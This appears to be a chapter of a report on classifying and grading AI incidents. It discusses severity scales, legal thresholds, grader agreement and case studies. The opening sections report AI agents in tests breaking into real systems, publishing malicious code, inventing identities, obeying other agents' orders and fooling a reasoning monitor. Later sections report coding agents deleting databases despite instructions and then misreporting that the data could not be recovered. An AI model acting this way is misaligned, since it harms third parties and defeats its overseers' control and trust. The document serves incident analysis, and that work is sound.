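OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. It found three break-ins in July and a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million more records without finding anything else as serious. In each test, Anthropic wanted the model to attack a fictional target. The instructions were wrong about internet access and set no limits on where the model could look for the secret text. The four models responded very differently, as the table shows.

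| Claude model | What it appeared to know | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth in September | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | That its target was a real company, which it assumed was part of the exercise | Took login details and user data, and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database |
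| Internal research model | Believed for most of the run that it was in a copy of the entire internet | Broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the company was real |

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model had stopped its attack on its own. By September it was less sure, because the model usually continued the attack when researchers restarted it from points in the same run, so its stopping may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence. It attacked much less often once researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that it had misjudged whether it had permission rather than simply disregarding the question.

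Mythos 5 also performed worst in later tests. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that its new software for monitoring models' reasoning would have missed the original incident because the software, like the model, accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated.

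The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. Unlike in Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. UK AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and invented online identities to win approval for it.

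Scientific American reported that the institute had not anticipated behaviour this severe. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm. The institute's technical paper, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, does not settle how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

Its follow-up in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, made an innocent misunderstanding look less likely. Researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked no less often, although it often said that such an attack would be harmful when they asked it separately.

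These agents were all trying to finish a task someone had given them. Their conduct is therefore a different problem from a criminal using AI to attack a company, and a much smaller one than losing control of a system far more capable than people.

### Where assessors would disagree about Hugging Face

Two assessors who applied the four questions to the Hugging Face break-in would immediately agree that AI systems contributed to the harm.

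They would probably also agree that nobody intended it. OpenAI did ask for break-ins, but only into practice software. The case is hard to classify because agents were giving one another orders. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. No person was behind that message. If a criminal had posted it, the case would have been malicious misuse.

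The two assessors might disagree on the third question, whether the agents knew that OpenAI would not want the attack. One could point to all the reasoning in which agents called the attack out of scope, and label the case misalignment. The other could object that Wijk and colleagues closely checked only 10 to 30 records for signs that the agents knew this, and that some agents may have taken the message board for a legitimate authority. OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate on other tasks, and its training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

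This second assessor's point is fair for individual agents but weak for the attack as a whole. The task instructions were clear, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent in the records they checked that concluded the attack was a proper part of its task. The case for misalignment is even stronger under the broad sense of "know" that Shah and colleagues use, because a tendency to cheat that a model picked up in training then counts as a reason within the system.

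There are better reasons to doubt the evidence. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model, and let OpenAI remove confidential details from their report. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. About 7% of the records contained actions that agents had falsified, mostly as obvious small tests. The investigators thought Sol might have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. That bias would make misalignment harder to see, so it is a weak reason to reject the label.

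The assessors could agree on misalignment and still disagree about whether OpenAI was negligent. The questions end once the assessors have an answer, so they don't cover the company's own conduct. One assessor might call OpenAI negligent because its staff had seen forbidden internet access six weeks before the attack and its monitoring software was not running where it was most needed. The other might reply that OpenAI had tested the barriers and that the agents got past them by combining previously unknown flaws.

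Both accounts are consistent with what OpenAI has published. Recklessness would be harder to show, because the managers who dealt with the July crash apparently did not know what the earlier team had seen. California's lawsuit may produce documents that settle some of this. The case most closely matches the second type in *TASRA*, an AI with a bigger effect than its creators expected, but proof that senior staff understood and accepted the danger would move it towards wilful indifference.

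One of them might also suggest that the cause was structural, since the attack would have gone ahead even if any one of the 700 agents had been removed. But nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so training it better could have prevented most of the attack. OpenAI alone could also have stopped the whole test. Competition with other AI companies may have encouraged OpenAI to test too hastily, as competition encouraged Uber's engineers to do, but the published investigations did not establish this.

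### What to write down

A record can keep one main label and still capture the facts behind such disputes, but it needs separate entries for what the responsible people knew and did, any outside pressure on them, and what the AI system appeared to know. The table gives these entries for four of the cases.

| Case | Main label | What people knew and did | Outside pressure | What the system appeared to know |
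|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | AI mistake | Engineers switched off emergency braking | Competitors, and a threat to close the unit | It had detected the woman in time to brake |
| Hugging Face | Misalignment | OpenAI missed early warnings; negligence is in dispute | Not established | Many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope |
| Opus 4.7 | AI mistake or misalignment, depending on the sense of "know" | Neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed the open internet connection | Not established | The company was real; it assumed it had permission |
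| UK AISI | Probably misalignment | Testers gave internet access on purpose | Not established | Uncertain, though later tests suggest indifference to real targets |

Under the OECD's definitions, the UK case is a hazard rather than an incident unless someone finds that it caused actual harm. "Not established" is a better entry for harm than "none", because the next assessor can then see that the question is still open.

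Every entry should include a date and source, since later evidence can overturn it. For example, Anthropic's change of view about Mythos 5 would have altered the entry on what the system appeared to know, but not the entries on what Anthropic intended and what harm followed.

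## How to grade the severity of a harm

An assessor who knows who caused a harm, and why, still needs a scale with fixed levels to grade its severity, so that "severe" means roughly the same thing in one hospital's records as in another's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) includes such a scale, published as part of the Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The scale ranges from a bruise to human extinction, and most of its problems come from that breadth.

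### The five levels

The scale grew out of two earlier papers. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) sorted harms from AI into categories for CSET, the Georgetown research group. They separated tangible harm, which an outsider can check, such as a broken arm or lost wages, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly, such as distress or a loss of trust. They left severity for a later version. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) described a tool that reads reports in the AI Incident Database and grades the harm in ten categories based on CSET's.

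Saeri and colleagues adapted both. They had six experts talk through their reasoning while using a draft, then adjusted the thresholds. The table gives the final version for the four areas of harm that are easiest to measure.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Infrastructure | Property damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | No disruption, or a brief local one, such as a local power cut | Under $10,000 | Under $10,000 |
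| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Significant local disruption, such as a power cut across a city | $10,000 to $1 million | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Regional disruption or failure of critical services, such as several towns without services or hospitals unable to function | $1 million to $100 million | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Regional or national collapse, such as several cities without power | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 million to $10 billion |
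| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Continental or global collapse, such as several countries without power | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

The other six areas are environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Most of these have levels described in words. For example, election interference is level 2 under democratic norms, and an authoritarian takeover is level 4. Privacy has some numerical thresholds. A leak of identifiable data about up to 1,000 people is level 2, one about up to a million people is level 3, and anything larger is at least level 4.

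The levels cover wide ranges of harm. In the money columns, each of levels 2 to 4 covers a hundredfold range. Level 4 for deaths is far wider, from about 100 to a million, so an air crash that kills 150 people and an epidemic that kills 900,000 get the same grade. An assessor should therefore always write the figure for the harm next to its level.

### Gaps and uneven steps

The scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion, because level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion, for both property damage and financial loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their draft started level 5 at $10 billion, but during testing they found that some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, and that researchers who study global catastrophes tend to start at $100 billion or more. They therefore raised the lower limit of level 5 but left the upper limit of level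 4 unchanged.

The change made sense for their survey, in which experts judged a whole kind of risk, such as fraud, over five years. Grading a single event is different, because fraud worldwide may well cost over $10 billion a year, but a single fraud of that size would be extraordinary. Until someone fixes the scale, the most accurate way to record such a loss is as "between 4 and 5", with the dollar figure.

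Level 5, the top of the scale, includes both a million deaths and human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, extinction would kill roughly 8,000 times as many, and nobody would be left to recover. An assessor who assigns level 5 must also state whether the harm would be a global catastrophe or an existential one.

The lower levels are ambiguous about injuries. Level 2 includes severe injuries to any number of people, as long as nobody dies. Suppose a chemical leak blinds 3,000 people and kills no one. The leak stays at level 2 if "casualties" at level 3 means deaths, as the wording of level 2 suggests, but goes up to level 4 if the word includes the injured, as it does in ordinary usage. Two careful assessors could therefore differ by two levels, so they need to agree on the definition before they start.

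The same level can also stand for very different amounts of harm in different areas. Level 3 starts at one death or a loss of $1 million, and level 4 at about 100 deaths or $100 million, a ratio of $1 million per death in both cases. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is only $100,000 per death. Mylius explicitly does not claim that a level in one category equals the same level in another, and Saeri and colleagues concede that their levels may not match across areas. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime, which the scale ranks with one million deaths, might belong with more than 100 million. They think agreeing on a better scale would take a separate Delphi study.

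The scale has no column for harm to animals or to AI systems, and psychological harm fits it badly. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of rules for deciding which incidents deserve international attention, using a similar five-level scale and ten documented cases. One case was the large number of fake sexual images that people made with the chatbot Grok, and another was psychological harm to people who talk to chatbots. Regulators had clearly treated both as severe, but neither reached level 4 in any category because that scale has no description that matches distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine those scores.

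### From a list of harms to a grade

These weaknesses affect how an assessor should use the scale, though they are not a reason to abandon it. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. List every kind of harm, using the ten areas as a checklist.
2. Grade each kind separately, from the facts.
3. Grade what happened apart from what could have happened.
4. Report the highest grade, the area it came from and how confident you are in it.

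The checklist matters because the most visible harm is often not the only one. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a Dutch Tax Authority system that wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Many families fell into debt, which is a financial loss. The system also accused immigrant families disproportionately, and an assessor who looked only at the debts would have missed this unequal treatment.

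For the second step, Mylius found it helped to hide the commentary, because opinions in the original news reports had contributed to wrong classifications. His tool uses a language model twice, first to summarise the reports and list the harms, then to grade the harms from that list alone. Human graders can do the same if one person extracts the facts and another, who hasn't read the headlines, assigns the levels.

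Actual and potential harm need separate grades because they can differ widely in severity. Hoffmann and Frase distinguish a "harm event" from a "harm issue", much as the OECD distinguishes an incident from a hazard. In one of Gomez and colleagues' test cases, a platform for AI agents had left its database exposed. The actual harm was level 2 or 3, but they judged that attackers who exploited the flaw could have caused harm at level 4 or 5. A single grade would have either understated the danger of the flaw or overstated the harm that occurred.

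Grades for potential harm are easy to inflate because almost any error could end in disaster if enough other things went wrong. The assessor should therefore write down what else would have had to happen. For example, a doctor can check the claim that "the patient could have died if her tumour had been a fast-growing one".

Suppose the patient whom the hospital scheduling system dropped from its list goes a month without treatment, then needs an operation she would otherwise have avoided and loses $15,000 in wages. Both harms are level 2. If her illness had been more aggressive, she might have died, which would be level 3. The entry would list an actual harm of 2, for injury and financial loss, with high confidence, and a potential harm of 3, depending on the type of illness, with moderate confidence.

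The highest grade should be reported instead of an average because an average can hide serious harm. One death with no other harm scores 3 in one area and 1 in the other nine, for an average of 1.2. But as the Grok case showed, a harm that scores 3 in five areas gets the same highest grade as one that scores 3 in only one, so the full list of grades should stay in the record.

The assessor also has to decide what counts as one harm. At the peak, people used Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that each image might score 2 or 3 alone, while the pattern across millions of images reaches 4 or 5. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the case never reached level 4 under the scale's own descriptions, so the higher grade seems to have come from their judgement of the whole. Still, they are right that grading the images one by one misses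 the size of the problem. European rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause.

Some harms never form a distinct incident. According to OpenAI figures cited by Gomez and colleagues, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This figure does not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, and the problem has no start date. Gomez and colleagues propose treating such conditions as banks treat fraud losses. A bank expects a certain amount of fraud, so it raises the alarm when losses exceed that amount rather than whenever fraud occurs. Similarly, the signal for these harms would be an unusual change in their rate.

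### Legal and company thresholds

Laws and company policies mostly set a single threshold above which some duty begins, rather than grading harms on a scale. They give the threshold a name such as "catastrophic" or "serious", but the name is a poor guide to how large a harm must be to reach it.

California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

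On the Delphi scale, 51 deaths are level 3 (substantial), while a loss of just over $1 billion is level 4 (severe). An incident that seriously injured 51 people but killed none would be level 2 on the stricter reading of "casualties". A "catastrophic" harm in California can therefore be up to three levels below a "catastrophic" one in the Delphi study. California's lower threshold is reasonable for its purpose, because a law that makes companies plan ahead would be of little use if it applied only to disasters that kill a million people. But the word has two meanings, which matters to anyone comparing a company's legal filings with expert surveys.

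SB 53 also makes severity depend on source. However many people die, the risk counts as catastrophic only if the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

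Suppose a grid agent misreads a sensor and causes a blackout in which 60 people die. The deaths would probably fall outside the law's definition, because the agent has not helped with a weapon, attacked a computer or escaped control, and an honest mistake is not murder. A blackout caused by criminals might also fall outside it if they supervised their agent closely throughout, since a human then oversaw the attack. An assessor therefore can't use the law to grade a harm's severity without knowing how the harm came about.

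A much smaller harm can still trigger a report. SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. An incident can also qualify without hurting anyone if a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers normally have 15 days to report, but only 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

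New York's RAISE Act will apply the same figures as California from 1 January 2027, according to the current text in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). Older descriptions of the Act, such as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), give an outdated threshold of 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, under the name "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The change lowered the casualty threshold from level 4 to level 3. Illinois has since passed a law with a nearly identical definition, which takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

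The European Union's AI Act has a far lower threshold. A "serious incident" can be a single death or serious harm to one person's health. It can also be a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Gomez and colleagues object that developers cannot test for much of this. The Act gives no measure of how ill a person must be for the harm to count as serious. A developer would also have to work out what a breach of each relevant rights obligation in EU law would look like in its own data.

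They find California's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion clear but too coarse. A breach that exposes 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm falls well short of both. They prefer the EU's rules for financial firms, which use several modest thresholds together, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or a cost of €100,000. These thresholds are easy to check, but they would need adapting for harms that do not involve a service outage.

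The OECD's definition of a "serious incident" closely resembles the EU's. The OECD defines a "disaster" as a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources. This definition includes no figures, and severity depends on where the harm happens. A week without power might be a disaster on a small island with one hospital, while a large country could cope with a loss of the same size. This is useful to an emergency planner deciding where to send help, but it makes cases from different countries hard to compare.

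AI companies use "severe harm" for the outcomes that their strictest safeguards are meant to prevent. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave it to society to decide which harms damage humanity enough to qualify. This caused a problem for the reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), who were checking DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The argument did not define severe harm. The reviewers replied that without a consensus in society, the company has to state what scale of harm it means. They set their own threshold at a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

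OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the policy that governs the company's safeguards against the most dangerous AI capabilities. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The table places all these thresholds on the Delphi scale. Where a threshold covers both deaths and injuries, the level is for deaths.

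| Threshold | People | Money | Delphi level for people | Delphi level for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | No figure | 3 | Unclear |
| OECD "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | No figure | 3 | Unclear |
| OECD "disaster" | No figure; depends on ability to cope | No figure | Unclear | Unclear |
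| California, New York and Illinois, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | 3 | 4 |
| New York's earlier "critical harm" | 100 or more deaths | $1 billion | 4 | 4 |
| Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, "severe harm" | 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Over $1 billion | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI in 2025, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | 4 | 5 |

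OpenAI's financial threshold for "severe" harm is over a hundred times California's threshold for "catastrophic" risk. OpenAI could therefore correctly conclude that a model poses no risk of severe harm under its own policy, even though the model poses a catastrophic risk under California law.

### How far two graders agree

A scale is only useful if different people get similar results from it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that tested how well people grade incidents, which the tracker uses AI to do. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports of ten incidents and graded the severity of ten types of harm for each incident, which gave 100 pairs of grades. They worked separately and could use only what was in the reports.

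Their agreement on severity came to 0.31 on a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa. This does not mean that they agreed 31% of the time. The statistic compares how far apart two graders are with how far apart they would be if somebody shuffled their grades at random. It gives each pair of grades a penalty equal to the square of the gap between them, so a gap of one level costs 1, a gap of two costs 4 and a gap of three costs 9. Then:

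weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

Suppose Ana and Ben grade four harms. Ana gives them levels 1, 1, 3 and 4, and Ben gives them 1, 2, 3 and 2. The penalty for each harm is the square of the difference between their grades, so the penalties are 0, 1, 0 and 4, for an average of 1.25. The penalty expected by chance is the average over all 16 pairings of one of Ana's grades with one of Ben's, which is 2.25.

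1 − (1.25 ÷ 2.25) = 0.44

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. By a common convention, scores from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect". The reviewers scored 0.31, which means their average penalty for disagreement was 69% of what chance would have produced. This is weak agreement for a grade that might decide whether an incident gets a proper investigation.

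The score is also rough, because it is based on only ten incidents. A different ten, or a different pair of reviewers, might have given a noticeably different score. The ten grades for each incident are also not independent, because a reviewer who misunderstands the report may get several of them wrong. Kappa can be low even when graders match most of the time, if nearly all the grades are at one level and chance agreement is therefore high. This may have lowered the score, since a typical incident does no harm in most of the ten areas. The MIT AI Risk Initiative itself points to incomplete reports, differences in the reviewers' experience and the amount of judgement the scale requires.

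After grading alone, the two reviewers discussed their differences and agreed on a final grade for each harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative then tested eight AI models against those agreed grades. Several matched them at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. However, the reviewers' score of 0.31 is easy to beat, and the comparison is uneven because the models were compared with agreed grades, while each reviewer was compared with the other's first attempt. In Mylius's earlier spot checks, his tool's severity grade differed from a human's by one or two levels in roughly 20% of incidents, most often in categories that depend on descriptions rather than numbers.

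Two people should grade any important case separately and then compare their grades and reasons. Their disagreements will often be about facts that someone can check. If they still disagree after discussion, a grade such as "3 or 4, depending on whether the later deaths count" is more useful to the next reader than either number alone.

### One power failure at three sizes

The table applies the scale to the burnt-out transmission line as the harm grows. An AI agent runs the grid in each case, and all the figures are invented.

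| | One line | Six towns | A whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | A line burns out and one district loses power for 20 minutes | The fault spreads; six towns lose power for two days and two hospitals cannot function | The fault spreads further; every large city loses power, some for a week |
| Deaths and injuries | None: level 1 | 12 deaths: level 3 | 900 deaths: level 4 |
| Infrastructure | Brief and local: level 1 | Hospitals and several towns: level 3 | National: level 4 |
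| Property damage | $400,000: level 2 | $30 million: level 3 | $2 billion: level 4 |
| Financial loss | $8,000: level 1 | $120 million: level 4 | $40 billion: between 4 and 5 |
| Highest grade | 2 | 4 | Between 4 and 5 |
| Above SB 53's figures? | No | No | Yes |

The grade for the single line is based on the cost of replacing it. An assessor who looked only at the disruption would have graded it 1, because customers barely noticed the power cut. The potential harm is higher, because the fault could have spread to the six towns if the protective switches had been slower. The assessor might therefore record "actual 2, potential 4" and note that the switches stopped the fault from spreading.

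In the six towns, the highest grade depends on one uncertain estimate. The power company first calculated that factories and shops lost $120 million in business. If a later calculation puts the loss at $90 million, the grade for that area and the overall grade both drop to level 3. The assessor should report level 4 with low confidence and add that every other area is at level 3. The number of deaths is also uncertain, because some of the 12 people who died were already very ill and doctors may disagree over whether the blackout killed them. But the level stays the same as long as the blackout caused between 1 and 99 deaths.

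The same case can meet one legal threshold and miss another. The blackout in the six towns is below both of California's figures, but one death is enough to make it a serious incident in the EU. It could also be a disaster under the OECD's definition if the towns could not manage without outside help. The national blackout easily passes California's casualty figure. It also passes the financial figure because of the $2 billion of damaged equipment, even though lost business may not count as lost property. But if the agent simply made a mistake, the California law's definition of catastrophic risk would probably still not cover it.

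Geography can change a grade on the Delphi scale, and not always sensibly. Suppose the national blackout had instead covered two small countries that share a grid, with the same 900 deaths and the same losses. The highest grade would rise to catastrophic, even though nobody was worse off, because "several countries without power" is the scale's example of level 5 for infrastructure. An assessor who reported "5, for infrastructure; 900 deaths" would be following the scale correctly, and the death count would keep readers from assuming that a million people had died.

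## Damaged equipment, lost data, injuries and small numbers of deaths

Levels 1 to 3 of the Delphi scale cover harms ranging from a scratched bumper to 99 deaths. The table pairs accidents with deliberate acts at these levels and grades the harm that actually happened.

| Kind of harm | Accident | Deliberate act |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A driverless car and a bus collide: probably level 1 | Researchers wreck a generator by remote command, without AI: on the line between 2 and 3 |
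| Data | A coding agent deletes a company's database and backups: probably level 2 | A criminal uses a coding agent to steal data and demand money: up to level 2 for each victim |
| Injury | A driverless car hits a child: level 1 | A soldier who had consulted a chatbot blows up a truck: level 1, or 3 if his own death counts |

The proportion of incidents that someone caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database. The proportion that came from AI systems lacking capability or robustness fell. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that accounts of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022. But the database relies on news stories, and one of its editors told Booth that some of the overall rise in incidents reflects closer media attention. Journalists also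 probably hear about deepfake scams more often than about accidents that a firm fixes quietly, such as a deleted file.

### A dented car and a wrecked generator

US regulators require operators of driverless cars to report even minor collisions, so these reports are a good source of cases involving minor property damage. In one case, a bus and a car operated by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, collided as the car was turning right at a junction in clear weather. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* records property damage but no injuries, airbag deployment or towing.

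The record includes no repair bill and no finding of fault, so the car's software may have done nothing wrong. Level 1 is a reasonable guess, although a light knock can break an expensive sensor and push the cost above $10,000. Low speed often keeps such damage small. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches.

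In March 2007, the Idaho National Laboratory and the US Department of Homeland Security ran the Aurora Generator Test to find out whether remote commands could destroy a diesel generator. It is the best-known demonstration of deliberate damage to a machine, and it involved no AI. A generator connected to the grid has to turn in step with the grid's alternating current. The researchers used a computer program to open the circuit breaker between the generator and the grid, let the generator drift out of step, and close the breaker again. The grid forced the generator back into step so violently that it jumped. After several rounds, the rubber coupling between the engine and the alternator broke up, and then the engine broke apart, throwing pieces as far as 80 feet. The test took about three minutes, including pauses to inspect the damage.

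The Runagates Club (2007), a blog, gives the generator's value as $1 million, the boundary between levels 2 and 3. It describes the destruction as partial, but according to Control Global, a trade publication, the laboratory scrapped the whole unit. A blog is a weak source for a figure that decides the grade, so an assessor would want the purchase records.

The damage stayed within one machine because the researchers used only the generator's own breaker, to protect the rest of the laboratory's grid. Control Global points out that an attacker would not be restricted in this way, and that the test was not an internet-based attack. An AI agent could send the same commands today, but it would first need access to the breaker, which the researchers already had. A relay that keeps the breaker from closing while the generator is out of step would hinder a saboteur and also protect the machine from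 an agent that switched the breaker by mistake.

### Deleted and stolen data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes to the live system, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion. The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback function that also covered databases. According to the software writer Jack Vanlightly, Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, ran the rollback and got his data back. A news report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Either way, the loss was temporary and probably belongs at level 1.

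In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single command to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion erased months of data and caused a 30-hour outage. Railway's chief executive helped to restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but PocketOS expected a full reconstruction to take weeks, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS has not published a loss in dollars. Its customers need the software to hand over cars, so an outage of more than a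 day suggests level 2, with low confidence.

The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a similar incident a month earlier, in which Anthropic's Claude Code deleted two and a half years of data, including backups, while moving a website to a new server. Backups protect against a faulty agent only if the agent cannot delete them, and both here and at PocketOS it had enough access to destroy them along with the original data.

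Nobody wanted any of these three deletions, so all are accidents, but whether they were mistakes or misalignment is less clear. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says that the agent misinterpreted a routine task, which would make it a mistake. The Replit agent had clear instructions to change nothing, so ignorance is a poor explanation for what it did. Both agents later produced confessions that featured prominently in headlines, but a model's own account is weak evidence of what it knew. The Replit agent was wrong even about whether the data still existed, which is much easier to check.

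In August 2025, Anthropic reported a deliberate case in which a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. He threatened to publish the data unless they paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude helped him break into networks, choose which files to take and decide how much to demand. Anthropic closed his accounts when it found out. A victim that paid $500,000 would have suffered a level 2 loss. If all 17 had paid that much, the total would have been $8.5 million, or level 3, so the grade depends on whether the assessor treats the thefts as one incident or 17.

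Claude Code was the tool in both the extortion and the website deletion, but the two harms have almost no remedies in common. A good backup can reverse an accidental deletion within hours, but it can't help a hospital whose patient records a criminal has stolen.

### A struck child and an exploding truck

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A Waymo employee assisting the cars remotely from Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation covering about 3,067 vehicles.

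The AI was driving, so it was clearly connected to the harm, but that does not show it drove badly. The actual harm, minor injuries, is level 1 on the Delphi scale. The potential harm is level 3, because the car could have killed the child if it had been going faster.

The deliberate case came a year earlier, on 1 January 2025, when Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion. The blast caused minor injuries to seven people and did not damage the hotel, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Green Beret who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*. The Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reports that police found he had planned the attack with the help of generative AI, including ChatGPT.

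The seven injuries are level 1. Livelsberger's death would raise the grade to 3, but he shot himself, so an assessor should list it separately and explain why. His own choice probably kept the toll down, since officials said his writings showed he did not intend to kill anyone else, and a different attacker with the same truck might have waited for a crowd.

Accounts differ on how much ChatGPT helped. Kevin McMahill, the Las Vegas sheriff, said it was the first case he knew of "on U.S. soil" in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device (MPR News, 2025). The experts in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed over whether the chatbot's role was a reason for concern. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given the user information already available online, along with warnings against doing harm. If that is right, ChatGPT saved him some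 time, but a search engine would have served him nearly as well.

### Deaths involving driverless cars

A driverless car can be involved in a death it did not cause. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, killing a passenger in another vehicle and a dog. Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that this was the first fatal US collision involving a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat, and that nobody was blaming the Waymo. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car struck him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

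Both deaths are level 3, but on these facts neither is clearly an AI harm, because a human driver caused the first impact each time. In the 2018 Uber crash, by contrast, the company had configured its system in a way that made the death more likely. Simply counting all three as "deaths involving driverless cars" would hide this difference.

### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Even a driverless car that does cause deaths may be worth having if human drivers would have caused more. Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year in some city, and that driverless cars with a death rate 80% lower take over half the driving. The remaining human drivers kill 50 people and the driverless cars kill 10:

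50 + (50 × 0.2) = 60

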